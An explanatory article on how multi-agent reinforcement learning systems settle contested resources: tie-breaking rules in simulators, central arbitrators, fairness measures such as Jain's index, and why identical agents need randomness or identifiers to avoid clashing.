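# Tie-breaking rules and central allocation for contested resources in multi-agent reinforcement learning

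## Contested resources and who decides

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. Often two or more of them try to use the same resource at once, such as a square on a grid, a radio channel, a place on a server or a charging point. The agents can settle who gets it among themselves, a rule at the resource can decide, such as a lottery or first come, first served, or a central controller can assign everything. These methods differ in how much value they waste and how evenly they share the rest.

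In a video that circulated in October 2026, driverless taxis from Waymo and Zoox met head-on on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars along both sides, and a Tesla Cybercab got caught up in the standoff. No such method was in place. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, and after several rounds the street was still blocked. Human drivers would have settled this with a glance or a wave, but each car ran its own company's software and had no way to negotiate with another brand. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, adds that robotaxi companies trained their cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way.

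Cars run by the same company can also block each other. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* describes two Waymos that touched at low speed while turning around in a dead-end street, blocking a third.

### Agents, policies and joint actions

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. Its policy maps what it has observed to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. After each step the environment returns a number called the reward, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. When there are several agents, the joint action is the list of actions they all take in one step.

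Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, write the quantity that agent *i* tries to make large as

$$V^i(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r^i(s_t, a^1_t, \dots, a^N_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step *t*, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward $r^i$ belongs to agent *i* alone, but it depends on the actions of all *N* agents. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, uses a model for teams, in which all the agents receive one common reward. There too the reward is a function of the joint action.

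When agents contest a resource, the best action for each usually depends on what the others do. Suppose two cars meet in a narrow street and each can go or wait. Going first is worth 10 to a car, following after the other has passed is worth 8, and if both go or both wait, neither gets anything. Let *q* be the probability that the other car goes. Going then earns 10(1 − *q*) on average and waiting earns 8*q*, so going is better when *q* is below 5/9 and waiting is better above that. The car cannot observe *q*, and if the other car is also learning, *q* changes while the first car is still estimating it.

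Many agents learn Q-values. A Q-value $Q(o_i, a)$ estimates the long-term reward that agent *i* can expect from taking action *a* after observing $o_i$. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, point out that an agent computes this estimate without knowing what the other agents are doing at that moment. A robot may therefore estimate the value of a free charger accurately and still drive to one that another robot has just taken.

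A contested resource is one that more agents request than it can serve at once. The number it can serve is its capacity, and a conflict, or collision, occurs when the agents that claim it in the same step exceed that capacity. A tie-breaking rule decides what each claimant then gets. *Learning to Contest* (2026) deals with the most severe kind of conflict, where either one agent wins the contested unit or the unit goes to waste. A charger with one socket is an example. Conflicts are usually milder on roads and servers, which are among the everyday cases in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025). One more commuter slows everybody a little without shutting anyone out.

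### Three arrangements

A central controller is a single decision-maker that sees all agents' requests or values and assigns the resources. In its fullest form, one policy takes every agent's observations as input and outputs the joint action. Such a policy can, for example, coordinate two robots' movements so that they never collide. *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, treats this form of control as the theoretical upper bound on performance because it amounts to perfect information and coordination.

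A central controller must choose from a joint action space that, as Amato notes, grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has five possible moves, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten robots have nearly ten million. Researchers also tend to reserve full central control for agents with a common goal, because it assumes that every agent will accept the controller's choices. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla have not given anyone the authority to make those choices for all three companies' cars.

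Kumar and Yeoh use a lighter form of central allocation. Each agent learns its own Q-values and reports them to an arbitrator, which chooses the feasible combination of actions with the highest total. The arbitrator needs the reported Q-values, the capacity of each resource and the power to enforce its choice, but it doesn't need to know how to do the agents' tasks, such as driving a robot.

In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use any available information during training, including the true state of the world and the other agents' actions. Training usually takes place in a simulator. During execution, each agent chooses its own action from what it can observe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the dominant approach for cooperating agents. In its formulation, each agent draws its action from a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$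 that depends only on its own observation. A critic, a second learned function that grades actions during training, can depend on the true state and every agent's action, written $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. Developers discard the critic once training ends. Amato writes that nobody has formally defined the approach, and he counts as centralised training any learning that uses information the agents will lack during execution. That includes parameter sharing, in which all agents run copies of one learned policy.

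Robots trained with a critic can all learn that two robots at one charger is a bad outcome. During deployment, however, the critic is not available to help determine which of two robots should turn back, and each robot has only its own view. That choice has to depend on something the robots can observe, on habits they learned separately in training, or on the tie-breaking rule.

In the worst case, the best policy is harder to find when the individual agents make the decisions than when a central controller does. Amato compares three versions of the problem. If a controller sees the full state, the time needed to find an optimal policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The growth is essentially exponential if the controller sees only part of the state, and essentially doubly exponential if each agent must act on its own partial view, because the search has to cover every combination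 of the agents' separate policies. Practical methods don't attempt to find the exact optimum, so little about any particular system follows from these results, but they do explain why designers of decentralised systems settle for approximations from the start.

Independent learners have no central stage. Each agent learns from its own actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. According to Amato, this method makes the fewest assumptions, can use any single-agent learning algorithm, and works whether the agents cooperate or compete. Sometimes it is the only option. *A Variational Inequality Approach* addresses games with thousands or millions of players, such as the morning commute, where no coordinator could observe everyone.

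The weakness of independent learning is the moving *q* of the two-car example on a larger scale. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) uses the standard term, non-stationarity, and gives the standard consequences as unstable learning and poor final policies. Perolat and colleagues show how severe the problem can be in a simulated orchard with twelve independent learners, where apples regrow faster near other apples and never regrow in a patch that the agents have stripped. The agents did well for about 900 episodes. Then they became skilled enough at picking to strip the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as at the start, when they moved at random. The harvest began to recover after roughly 1,500 episodes, once agents had learned to knock one another out of the game temporarily,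 which left fewer pickers. The group's harvest fell for a long stretch even though every agent was improving its own policy throughout. Independent learners face the same difficulty with a charger, although agents contest it in a single step rather than over time.

### Small arbitrators

Kumar and Yeoh contrast their arbitrator with systems whose agents act independently, where first come, first served or a random tie-break decides who gets a contested resource. They add that such systems are much more common than central arbitration in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

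A system that settles contested claims by lottery still has an arbitrator, though people often describe it as having none. If two robots claim a charger and the charger's software picks one at random, that software is the arbitrator, because it collects the claims, applies a rule and enforces the result. It has data only on the claims for that charger, not on what a charge is worth to either robot or whether the next charger is free. It can turn a robot away but can't send it elsewhere. In a simulation, the environment's code does this job, which Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) call "tie-breaking" in *PettingZoo*, their paper on a software library for multi-agent experiments.

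How close a system comes to having "no arbitrator" therefore depends on how much the decider sees and how much its orders control. *SCARCE* (2026) describes an intermediate case. Several AI coding agents, each with its own task and hard deadline, share one machine for compiling and testing their programs, and only one can use it at a time. A scheduler hands out the slots, but the agents decide the order through an auction, using credits they receive at the start. Each agent declares the position it wants, the slot length it needs and its bid, gives its reasons, and may send another agent a private message. Each then votes on the order, the length of every slot and the payment. Like the charger's lottery, the scheduler covers a single resource, but the allocation reflects far more information about what each agent needs.

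The street in Austin is at the bottom of the scale because nobody collected claims there. The only rule was that two cars can't occupy the same space, and under that rule no car got the contested resource.

### Efficiency and evenness

Efficiency here is the value delivered divided by the most that any allocation could deliver. Kumar and Yeoh instead use the word for the agents' total reward, and Perolat and colleagues use it for the total reward per time step. Totals are enough to compare two rules on one problem. Dividing by the best possible total makes results comparable across problems of different sizes, if that best total can be computed.

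Evenness needs a separate measure, and the usual one is Jain's index. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proposed it for computer networks. If agent *i* receives $x_i$ and there are *n* agents, the index is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum x_i\right)^2}{n \sum x_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when all receive the same and 1/*n* when one agent gets everything. Suppose three agents receive 6, 3 and 0, and the best allocation would have delivered 12 in total:

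Efficiency = (6 + 3 + 0) / 12 = 0.75
Jain's index = 9² / (3 × (36 + 9 + 0)) = 81 / 135 = 0.60

Jain and colleagues explain their fairness index with the example of dividing 20 dollars among 100 people. If everyone gets 20 cents, the index is 1. If ten people get two dollars each and the rest get nothing, it is 0.10. When *k* of *n* people share everything equally, the index is *k*/*n*, the fraction of people favoured. Older measures are harder to interpret. Variance depends on the unit, so payments of 1, 3 and 5 dollars have a variance of 4 in dollars and 40,000 in cents. The ratio of the smallest share to the largest ignores everyone in between. If the middle payment rises from 3 to 4 dollars, that ratio stays at 1/5, while Jain's index rises from 0.77 to 0.79.

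The index does not depend on the total payoff, so a rule that gives each agent a tenth of what it could have had still scores a perfect 1 if all the payoffs are equal. It is undefined (0/0) if a collision leaves every agent with nothing. It also rises when every agent receives the same extra amount. Payoffs of 1 and 0 score 0.5, while payoffs of 11 and 10 score almost 1, although the gap is the same. Adding a fixed reward for taking part therefore raises a system's fairness score without changing who wins any conflict.

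Jain and colleagues also keep the choice of *x* separate from the formula. In a network, *x* might be waiting time or the amount of data each user gets through, and a rule can be perfectly even on one and uneven on the other. Where one customer has paid twice as much as another, they divide each customer's share by what that customer is entitled to before applying the index. Perolat and colleagues base their measure on the Gini coefficient, a standard statistic of income inequality. It gives 0.56 for the three agents above, where Jain's index gives 0.60, and scores from the two measures can't be compared directly.

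A lottery can look fair before the draw but unfair after it. A rule is fair ex ante if the agents have equal chances before the draw, and fair ex post if they hold equal amounts afterwards.

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, use two small cases to distinguish equal chances from a fair result. When two agents want one indivisible item, one must go without, so the most a rule can offer is an equal chance, which a coin toss provides. If there are two equally good items and the winner of the toss takes both, the chances are still equal, but the result is plainly unfair because the rule could have given each agent one item. *Best of Both Worlds* (2020) makes the same point about any number of goods. Giving them all to one randomly drawn agent gives everyone equal prospects but leaves everyone except the winner with nothing.

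Jain's index can measure the fairness of either expected or actual shares. For a coin toss over one item, the expected shares are one half each, so the index is 1. The actual shares are 1 and 0, so the index is 0.5 whichever agent wins. Over many tosses, the index of the actual totals tends towards 1. If one agent has won 55 of 100 tosses and the other 45, it is 0.99. A reported fairness score therefore means little without the period it covers, and a high score over 100 tosses doesn't help a robot whose battery runs out after the first.

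### Three robots and two chargers

Three robots, A, B and C, need to charge, and there are two chargers. Each charger serves one robot. The chargers are not equally useful to every robot, because one may be nearer or faster. The values are:

| | Charger 1 | Charger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 8 |
| Robot B | 9 | 2 |
| Robot C | 4 | 3 |

All three robots prefer charger 1, though by very different margins. One of them will get no charger and receive 0.

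## How simulators settle conflicting actions

Suppose all three robots head for charger 1 in the same step. In the usual mathematical model, a partially observable stochastic game, the agents all act at once. But Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Agent Environment Cycle Games* that a simulator updates one agent at a time, in some internal order, unless its developers have written complicated parallel code. Every simulator in which agents can conflict therefore has a tie-breaking rule, and if the developers didn't choose one, the update order may serve as one.

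Terry and colleagues use the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, that both try to step onto the same empty square. The simulator gives both agents their observations, collects both actions and then carries them out in the order of its agent list. Alice comes first, so Alice moves onto the square. By the time the simulator reaches Bob, Bob's observation of an empty square is out of date, and Bob stays put because the square is full. If Bob had been first on the list, Bob would have taken the square. Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which the program happens to process the actions.

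Processing order can matter even when agents aren't competing for anything. If Alice stands directly in front of Bob in a corridor and both step forward, there is room for both moves. But if the program moves Bob first, Alice is still in his way.

### What the claimants receive

Let *m* agents claim one resource that is worth *v* to each of them. Simulators use five main rules.

| Tie-breaking rule | What each claimant gets | Total delivered |
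|---|---|---|
| All blocked | 0, and the resource stays free | 0 |
| Resource destroyed | 0, sometimes with a penalty | 0 or less |
| One winner by lot | *v* with probability 1/*m*, otherwise 0 | *v* |
| One winner by list position | *v* for the agent the list favours, 0 for the rest | *v* |
| Equal split | *v*/*m* | *v* |

A lottery and an equal split both give each claimant *v*/*m* on average, so an agent that cares only about its average reward has the same incentive to claim under either rule. That average is harder to learn under the lottery, because each contest gives an agent everything or nothing. Allocating by list position gives out the same total as the lottery, but to the same agent every time, and a researcher who plots only the team's total reward won't see the difference. It can also be mistaken for first come, first served, although all claims in a step arrive at the same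 time.

The totals match only when the claimants value the resource equally. If all three robots claim charger 1, a list that ranks A first yields 10, a list that ranks C first yields 4, and a lottery averages (10 + 9 + 4)/3, or about 7.7.

The rule also affects how readily agents claim resources. Suppose a rival claims a resource worth 10 with probability *q*. If conflicts block both agents, claiming it earns 10(1 − *q*) on average. If a lottery settles conflicts, claiming earns 10(1 − *q*/2). When *q* is 0.1, these come to 9 and 9.5. If conflicts block both agents and also carry a penalty of 100, claiming earns 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is −1 at the same *q*, and an agent does better to stay away whenever *q* exceeds 1/11. The grid world in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) has a penalty of this size. Two agents that land on the same square end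 the run with a reward of −100, while an agent that reaches its goal and leaves gets 0.

### Rules in current benchmarks

In multi-agent path finding, each agent has to cross a grid to its own goal without colliding with the others. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator for this task in which agents that pick the same cell all stay where they were, with an option that lets one of them move. The simulator's online documentation, *Collision Systems*, lists three modes: both agents stay put, the agent with the higher index moves, or agents overlap freely. It gives the index rule as the default, which differs from the default in the paper. Two research groups could therefore both report results on POGEMA using different tie-breaking rules, and only their configuration files would show the difference.

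Other path-finding work treats conflicts as illegal moves. *Ensembling Prioritized Hybrid Policies for Multi-agent Pathfinding* (2024) prohibits vertex conflicts, where two agents occupy one cell, and edge conflicts, where two agents swap cells. These rules define a valid solution, but a learned policy can still propose moves that break them, and the program then has to change an agent's move.

Some general-purpose tools don't specify how they settle conflicts. *DeepMind Lab2D* (Beattie, Köppe et al., 2020) describes a grid-world engine in which each position on a layer holds at most one piece, and a piece's state change fails if its new position is already occupied. The paper doesn't specify which of two pieces the engine handles first. Similarly, in the description of POSGGym's *Level Based Foraging*, an agent moves if the cell is not occupied, but no rule covers two agents that enter an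 empty cell together. If the code behind such a description processes agents in sequence, the conflict is settled as in Alice and Bob's game.

Two versions of the same warehouse task use very different rules. In the original, RWARE, robots carry shelves through narrow corridors, and the developers wanted as much movement as possible. According to *The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, when several robots try to enter one location, the simulator favours a robot that is also blocking others, and otherwise picks arbitrarily. This is the only rule in this group that depends on the situation. Letting the blocking robot through frees the robots behind it, while a lottery might pick a robot whose move helps nobody else.

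The company InstaDeep rewrote the task for faster hardware. In InstaDeep's *RobotWarehouse Environment*, the episode ends when two agents collide. The robots lose every delivery they might still have made, so the rule works like a penalty that is largest early in the episode. *Differences in performance using Jumanji's version of RWARE*, from the developers of the learning-algorithm library Mava, reports that the task seemed harder. Agents more easily got stuck in local optima, meaning habits that no small change improves, in which episodes never ran to full length. Mava's developers also trained agents on a version that let robots share a cell. That version removes the conflict altogether, so it can show how much the harsh rule hurts performance but can't show how the original rule compares.

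Level-Based Foraging is the clearest example of a split. Agents and pieces of food have numerical levels, and a group can pick up a piece only if its members' levels add up to at least the food's level. The code in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning environment* divides the reward in proportion to level:

$$r_i = \frac{\ell_i\, F}{F_{\text{total}} \sum_j \ell_j}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the level of agent *i*, *F* is the level of the food, the sum covers the agents that helped to load it, and $F_{\text{total}}$ is the total level of all the food in the episode. Agents share the reward in proportion to their levels. If agents of levels 1 and 2 load food of level 3 and $F_{\text{total}}$ is 6, they receive 1/6 and 1/3. Two agents of the same level would receive 1/4 each.

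### The order of the trains

Flatland is a rail simulator in which trains travel across a grid from set starting places to their targets. *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021) explains that at each step a train can go forward, turn left or right, stop or carry on as before, but can't reverse. The simulator used to process trains in index order, unlocking each moving train's old cell and locking its new one before checking the next train's move. As a result, according to *Unordered close-following agents*, an entry in AIcrowd's issue tracker for the project, a train could move into a cell that a lower-numbered train had just left, but not into one that a higher-numbered train was about to leave in the same step.

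Train 1 could therefore follow close behind train 0, but train 0 had to leave an empty cell behind train 1. In a line of trains in random order, about half the neighbouring pairs would need such a gap, so a hundred trains would take up roughly 150 cells. Flatland's organisers calculated that closing the gaps would get up to 50% more trains through a junction in the same number of steps. Many entrants using planning methods from operations research had worked around this by sending trains out in the favourable order. The organisers thought learning agents would find that harder.

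The repaired program checks all the moves before it carries out any. It records each train's position as a point in a network and each intended move as an arrow to another point, so trains in a line form a chain. If the front train stops, the program stops the trains behind it too. Otherwise, they all advance together. The organisers made this the new standard and saw a slight improvement when they trained existing models on it. The change removed conflicts that the code itself had created, but the organisers kept index order for settling real ones, such as two trains merging at a junction or meeting head-on.

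### Cleaning beams and moving evaders

Terry and colleagues reported two more ordering problems in 2020 and 2021, both in popular environments.

One was in a 2019 open-source version of the sequential social dilemma games, where actions that benefit an agent in the short run hurt the whole group later. In Cleanup, one of these games, agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but apples appear only if somebody cleans the river. An agent cleans by firing a beam that reaches up to five tiles and stops at the first dirty one.

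When two agents tried to enter the same space, the program picked one at random, but it always fired beams in list order, so the same actions could have different results depending on how the agents were numbered. Terry and colleagues show this with two dirty tiles, one near and one far. Agent 1 fires first and cleans the near tile, and agent 2's beam then passes over it and cleans the far one. If the two agents swap numbers but keep their positions and actions, the agent that cleaned the far tile fires first. Its beam now stops at the near tile, and the far tile stays dirty.

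The bug shows that a simulator can settle conflicts over squares fairly but still be biased in how it settles conflicts over beams, so a user who checked only the movement rule would have missed it. Terry and colleagues didn't measure how the bug changed what agents learned, so its practical effect is unknown. They also don't record a fix to the 2019 code. Researchers still use the game. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the versions in two other collections, Melting Pot and SocialJax, to test eight language models.

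The other problem was in pursuit, where eight pursuers try to surround 30 evaders that move at random. Each pursuer that helps to surround an evader gets a reward of 5. The program moved the pursuers, then the evaders, and only then checked for captures. A pursuer could therefore choose the right move and get no reward because the evader had since moved. Moving the evaders last was deliberate, but it made the pursuers' rewards depend partly on random movement they couldn't control.

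Terry and colleagues removed the noisy part by swapping two lines of code. They trained agents four times with and without the change, using parameter sharing. With the Ape-X DQN algorithm, the changed version did better every time and earned 22.03% more total reward on average. With PPO, the gain was 16.12%. Some of these gains may come from a slightly easier game rather than better learning, because the swap may have made the program count captures before the evaders could escape. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

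According to PettingZoo's current *Pursuit* documentation, the library version already includes the improvement. The developers also changed other things, including how pursuers share rewards, so scores from different versions of Pursuit aren't directly comparable.

### Acting in turn

Terry and colleagues' remedy is the Agent Environment Cycle, a different model of the game that they built into PettingZoo. Agents take turns observing and acting, and the program updates the state after each action. The environment can take a turn of its own, for example to move the evaders. After each turn, every agent may receive a partial reward, and an agent's reward for an action is the sum of the partial rewards it receives until its next turn. In pursuit, a developer can therefore see the reward from the pursuers' moves separately from the reward from the evaders' moves.

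A function ν(*s*, *i*, *a*, *j*) gives the probability that agent *j* acts next after agent *i* takes action *a* in state *s*. The order can therefore be fixed, random, or dependent on what has happened.

Under this model, Alice moves onto the square, and Bob observes that it is full before he acts, so he can go elsewhere. Terry and colleagues claim that software built this way prevents the whole class of race conditions. The library's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, contains a more cautious claim, that the model is meant to "minimize the potential" for certain common bugs.

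Taking turns makes the order of moves explicit, but that order can still favor one agent. Alice still gets the square because she moves first. If the three robots take turns and C always goes first, C can take charger 1, for a value of 4, before A or B moves. No robots collide and every observation is accurate, but the fixed order still determines who gets the best charger. A developer can randomize the turn order through ν, but the model doesn't require it.

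Taking turns also changes the game if the real agents would have to commit at the same moment, as two robots setting off for one charger might. Terry and colleagues prove that their turn-based model can still represent such games. Each of *N* agents chooses its action in turn without seeing the others' choices, and the environment then resolves all the actions in one further step, so one simultaneous step becomes *N* + 1 turns. If two agents claim the same square, that last step needs a tie-breaking rule, as the original game did.

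Stepping agents one at a time also becomes slow in very large simulations, and Terry and colleagues expected real performance problems well above 10,000 agents. PettingZoo therefore has a second interface that accepts all agents' actions together and can run faster with many agents. Agents that use it choose their moves before any of them has moved, so the rule in the environment's code again settles any conflicts.

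## Why identical agents choose the same resource

A tie-breaking rule applies only when agents choose the same resource. Copies of one policy do this more often than agents that differ, and in the worst case they do it every time.

Suppose two identical robots are equally far from two free chargers. Both run the same deterministic policy, which always gives the same action for the same observation. Their observations match, so both drive to the same charger, say charger 1. If both are blocked there, each observes that it failed to get charger 1 and that charger 2 is free, so both drive to charger 2 and collide again. Further attempts don't help. Neither does further training, because any change to the shared policy changes both robots' behaviour in the same way.

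Parameter sharing makes identical agents common. It keeps the model small and makes training more stable, as Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) note in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, call parameter sharing standard for teams of interchangeable agents.

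### Angluin's impossibility proof

It might seem that the robots could simply talk to each other. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that talking isn't enough. Her problem was leader election, in which a network of identical machines must end up with exactly one machine in the state "leader". The argument is easiest to follow for machines in a ring that exchange messages in rounds, and Aspnes, in *Leader election*, gives a short version:

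1. All the machines start in the same state and run the same deterministic program.
2. Each machine therefore sends the same messages to its neighbours.
3. Each machine therefore receives the same messages.
4. With the same program, state and messages, every machine moves to the same new state, and the next round begins as the last one did.

If one of a group of identical machines declares itself leader, all the others do so in the same round. This result also applies to robots sharing a single charger, because if identical robots could always agree on which of them gets it, the winner would be a leader.

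The proof also covers networks that are only partly symmetric. *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, by Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, describes Angluin's general condition that the network can be folded onto a smaller one so that every machine's connections look the same before and after. For example, a ring of eight machines folds onto a ring of four. Machines on opposite sides of the larger ring are then always in the same state, so neither can become the only leader.

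Angluin's proof does not apply if the machines can flip coins, because their flips may come out differently. Aspnes points out that even then, no program can guarantee a single leader within a fixed time. If a program always finished within ten rounds, it would have to finish even when every machine got the same flips, and then the machines would again behave as deterministic copies.

### The XOR game

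Fu and colleagues reduce the problem to two agents with two actions each. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. They call this the XOR game, after "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Suppose both agents run one policy that picks action 1 with probability α. They draw independently, so their actions differ with probability

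$$2\alpha(1-\alpha)$$

A deterministic policy has α equal to 0 or 1 and scores 0. The best shared policy has α = 1/2 and scores 0.5. Training pushes a shared policy towards α = 1/2, because the score rises with α below that value and falls above it. If developers then run the policy greedily, so that each agent always takes its most probable action, the two agents choose the same resource and score 0.

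If the agents have separate policies, with probabilities α and β of choosing action 1, the score becomes α(1 − β) + β(1 − α), and its slope with respect to α is 1 − 2β. If the random starting weights put β at 0.45, the slope for α is positive, so α climbs above 1/2. This makes the slope for β negative and drives β down further, until one agent always takes action 1 and the other always takes action 2. The starting weights determine which agent takes which action. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies can learn a perfect outcome through policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust action probabilities directly.

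Value decomposition can't represent the true rewards of the XOR game, even when the agents have separate networks. It learns one Q-value for the team and splits it into a Q-value for each agent, so that the team's best joint action consists of each agent's own best action. If agent 1's Q-values favour action 1, then the joint action in which agent 1 takes action 2 and agent 2 takes action 1 can't be among the best, although it earns the full reward. If neither agent's Q-values favour either action, all four joint actions get the same value, although two of them earn nothing.

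Fu and colleagues extended the game to a grid called Bridge. Two agents start on opposite sides of a bridge wide enough for one, and each must reach the other's starting point. They can't swap places, so one has to step aside and wait. Each agent loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from its goal, and the best possible score is −0.48. A shared policy averaged −0.64 over three training runs. Agents with separate policies reached −0.48 every time, as did agents that shared one network but received their own ID number as an extra input. Two value-decomposition methods, QMIX and QPLEX, scored much lower, at −1.18 and −1.48.

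An ID number is easy to add, and it can matter a lot in larger games. In a StarCraft benchmark battle where five marines face six, a shared policy had a median win rate of 89.1% with ID numbers and 35.3% without them. In another battle, MMM2, the ID made no real difference (90.6% and 92.3%), probably because units usually differ in position and health. Fully separate networks won only 13.0% of the time in MMM2, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the number of parameters. They advise developers to include agent-specific information in the policy's input and to consider separate networks only for small teams.

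### The ceiling for independent choices

The XOR result has a general form. Let *N* agents each pick one of *K* targets at random, independently and with the same probabilities. The chance that they all pick different targets is at most

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right)$$

If agents choose each of the *K* targets with equal probability, the first agent can pick anything, the second avoids the first agent's target with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both taken targets with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives the formula, which also solves the birthday problem. Unequal probabilities make a clash more likely. For two agents, the chance of a clash is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is smallest when they are all equal. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove the bound for any number of agents.

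N = 2, K = 2: 1 − 1/2 = 0.50
N = 3, K = 3: (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 2/3) = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

The second case applies to the three robots if waiting counts as a third target. If the robots choose independently with the same probabilities, there is at most a 22% chance that one goes to each charger and the third waits. With five agents and five targets, the chance that each agent picks a different target is below 4%.

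The formula depends only on *N* and *K*, so training, prompting or changing how random the policy is cannot raise its value. But it gives only the chance of a perfect split, which is a strict standard for some resources. When two robots claim the same charger and a lottery settles it, one of them still gets a charge, whereas a clash in the XOR game earns nothing.

### What can tell agents apart

To beat the ceiling, the agents need some difference between them and a shared rule that turns it into different actions.

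Fixed identifiers are the simplest way to tell identical machines apart. If every machine has its own number, the machines can agree that the largest number wins. This works only if someone assigns the identifiers and they stay unique. Boldi and colleagues note that identifiers can be lost or corrupted, and that it is unclear how a network could assign them without a central authority.

Agents may also observe different things. Robots A, B and C value the chargers differently, but all three still go to charger 1 if their policy is "take the charger worth most to you". They can avoid this conflict by all using a different deterministic policy, in which each robot goes to charger 2 if it is worth at least 5 to that robot, otherwise to charger 1 if that is worth at least 5, and otherwise waits. A then takes charger 2, B takes charger 1 and C waits. The threshold of 5 works for the values in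 this table, but with other values two robots could go to the same charger.

Random numbers can break the tie if the agents announce them before acting, so that they can rank themselves by number. Private random numbers can help spread agents over many servers, but the ceiling still applies because each agent chooses independently. Patil and colleagues prove that if each of *n* identical agents broadcasts *k* random bits, their best chance of all acting differently equals the chance that all their bit strings differ. That chance follows the same product, with 2<sup>*k*</sup> in place of *K*. Three agents that broadcast ten bits each succeed with probability of about 0.997, compared with 0.22 without a broadcast, because they now draw from 1,024 numbers instead of choosing among three targets.

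Agents can also avoid clashes by acting in turn, since a later agent can see what an earlier one has taken. Fu and colleagues tested this with four agents and four actions, where only 24 of the 256 joint actions avoid a clash. Policies that acted in sequence learned to produce all 24, while separate policies settled on just one of them. Patil and colleagues object that somebody must still decide who goes first, which again means choosing between identical agents.

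Finally, the tie-breaking rule can give identical agents different observations. After a lottery, one robot has observed a win and the other a loss, so they can act differently from then on even if their policies are identical. A rule that blocks both robots creates no such difference.

### Diamond Attention

Patil and colleagues built the broadcast of random numbers into a neural network. Attention, a part of a network, combines information about several items, giving each a learned weight. A mask sets chosen weights to zero, so those items have no influence. Their design, Diamond Attention, applies attention to two groups, the agents and the tasks.

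At every step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. It then masks every agent with a lower number, but never the tasks. If three robots choosing among chargers draw 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the robot with 0.7 considers only the chargers. The robot with 0.5 also considers the robot with 0.7, and the robot with 0.2 considers the chargers and both other robots. The robots act simultaneously, so none sees another's choice, but each has a different input to the same network.

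Patil and colleagues tested it on the XOR game and on a three-agent version in which all three must choose different actions. In each cell below, the first number is the success rate when agents take their most probable action, and the second is the rate when they sample from their policy.

| Method | 2 agents, 2 actions | 3 agents, 3 actions | 3 actions, trained with 2 agents, run with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
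| Six standard or recent methods | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.22 | 0.0 / 0.22 |
| Multi-Agent Transformer, which acts in turn | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.44 |
| Diamond Attention | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The six baselines score exactly 1/2 and 2/9, the two ceilings. Patil and colleagues describe them as deterministic methods stuck near 0.5, but the policies score 0.5 when their actions are drawn at random and 0 when run deterministically. Diamond Attention scored the same as the baselines when its mask was removed or replaced with dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random. Dropout adds noise but doesn't give the agents a common ranking.

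In the last column, Diamond Attention does worse than agents choosing at random. It scores zero even with random draws, so at least two of the three agents clashed every time. The agents had probably learned an action for each of two ranks but no separate action for a third.

A random ranking lets agents act differently, but they must still learn what to do at each rank. With five agents and five actions, training no longer converged, even with intermediate rewards. Random play almost never succeeds at that size, so the learner has very little to learn from.

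Diamond Attention adapted better to changes in team size when the task gave agents more information. After training with four agents on a task of spreading out over landmarks, it performed well with two to eight. In a simplified version of StarCraft, the masked policy trained on a small battle won 49.7% of games in a larger one, while the versions without the mask or with dropout won none. In the battle they trained on, however, the masked version won only 83.2% of games, while the other versions won all of theirs.

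### Copies of a language model

Teams of language-model agents often consist of several instances of one model, which amounts to parameter sharing. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in one-shot games against copies of themselves, without communication. They told each model that its counterparts ran the same model, and they rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't be mistaken for coordination. They scored outcomes on a scale where 0 matched a standard equilibrium for uncoordinated players and 1 was the best joint outcome.

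Games that reward agents for choosing different actions were the hardest. Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in these games, close to the worst possible result, although the same models scored above 0 in games that reward matching actions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

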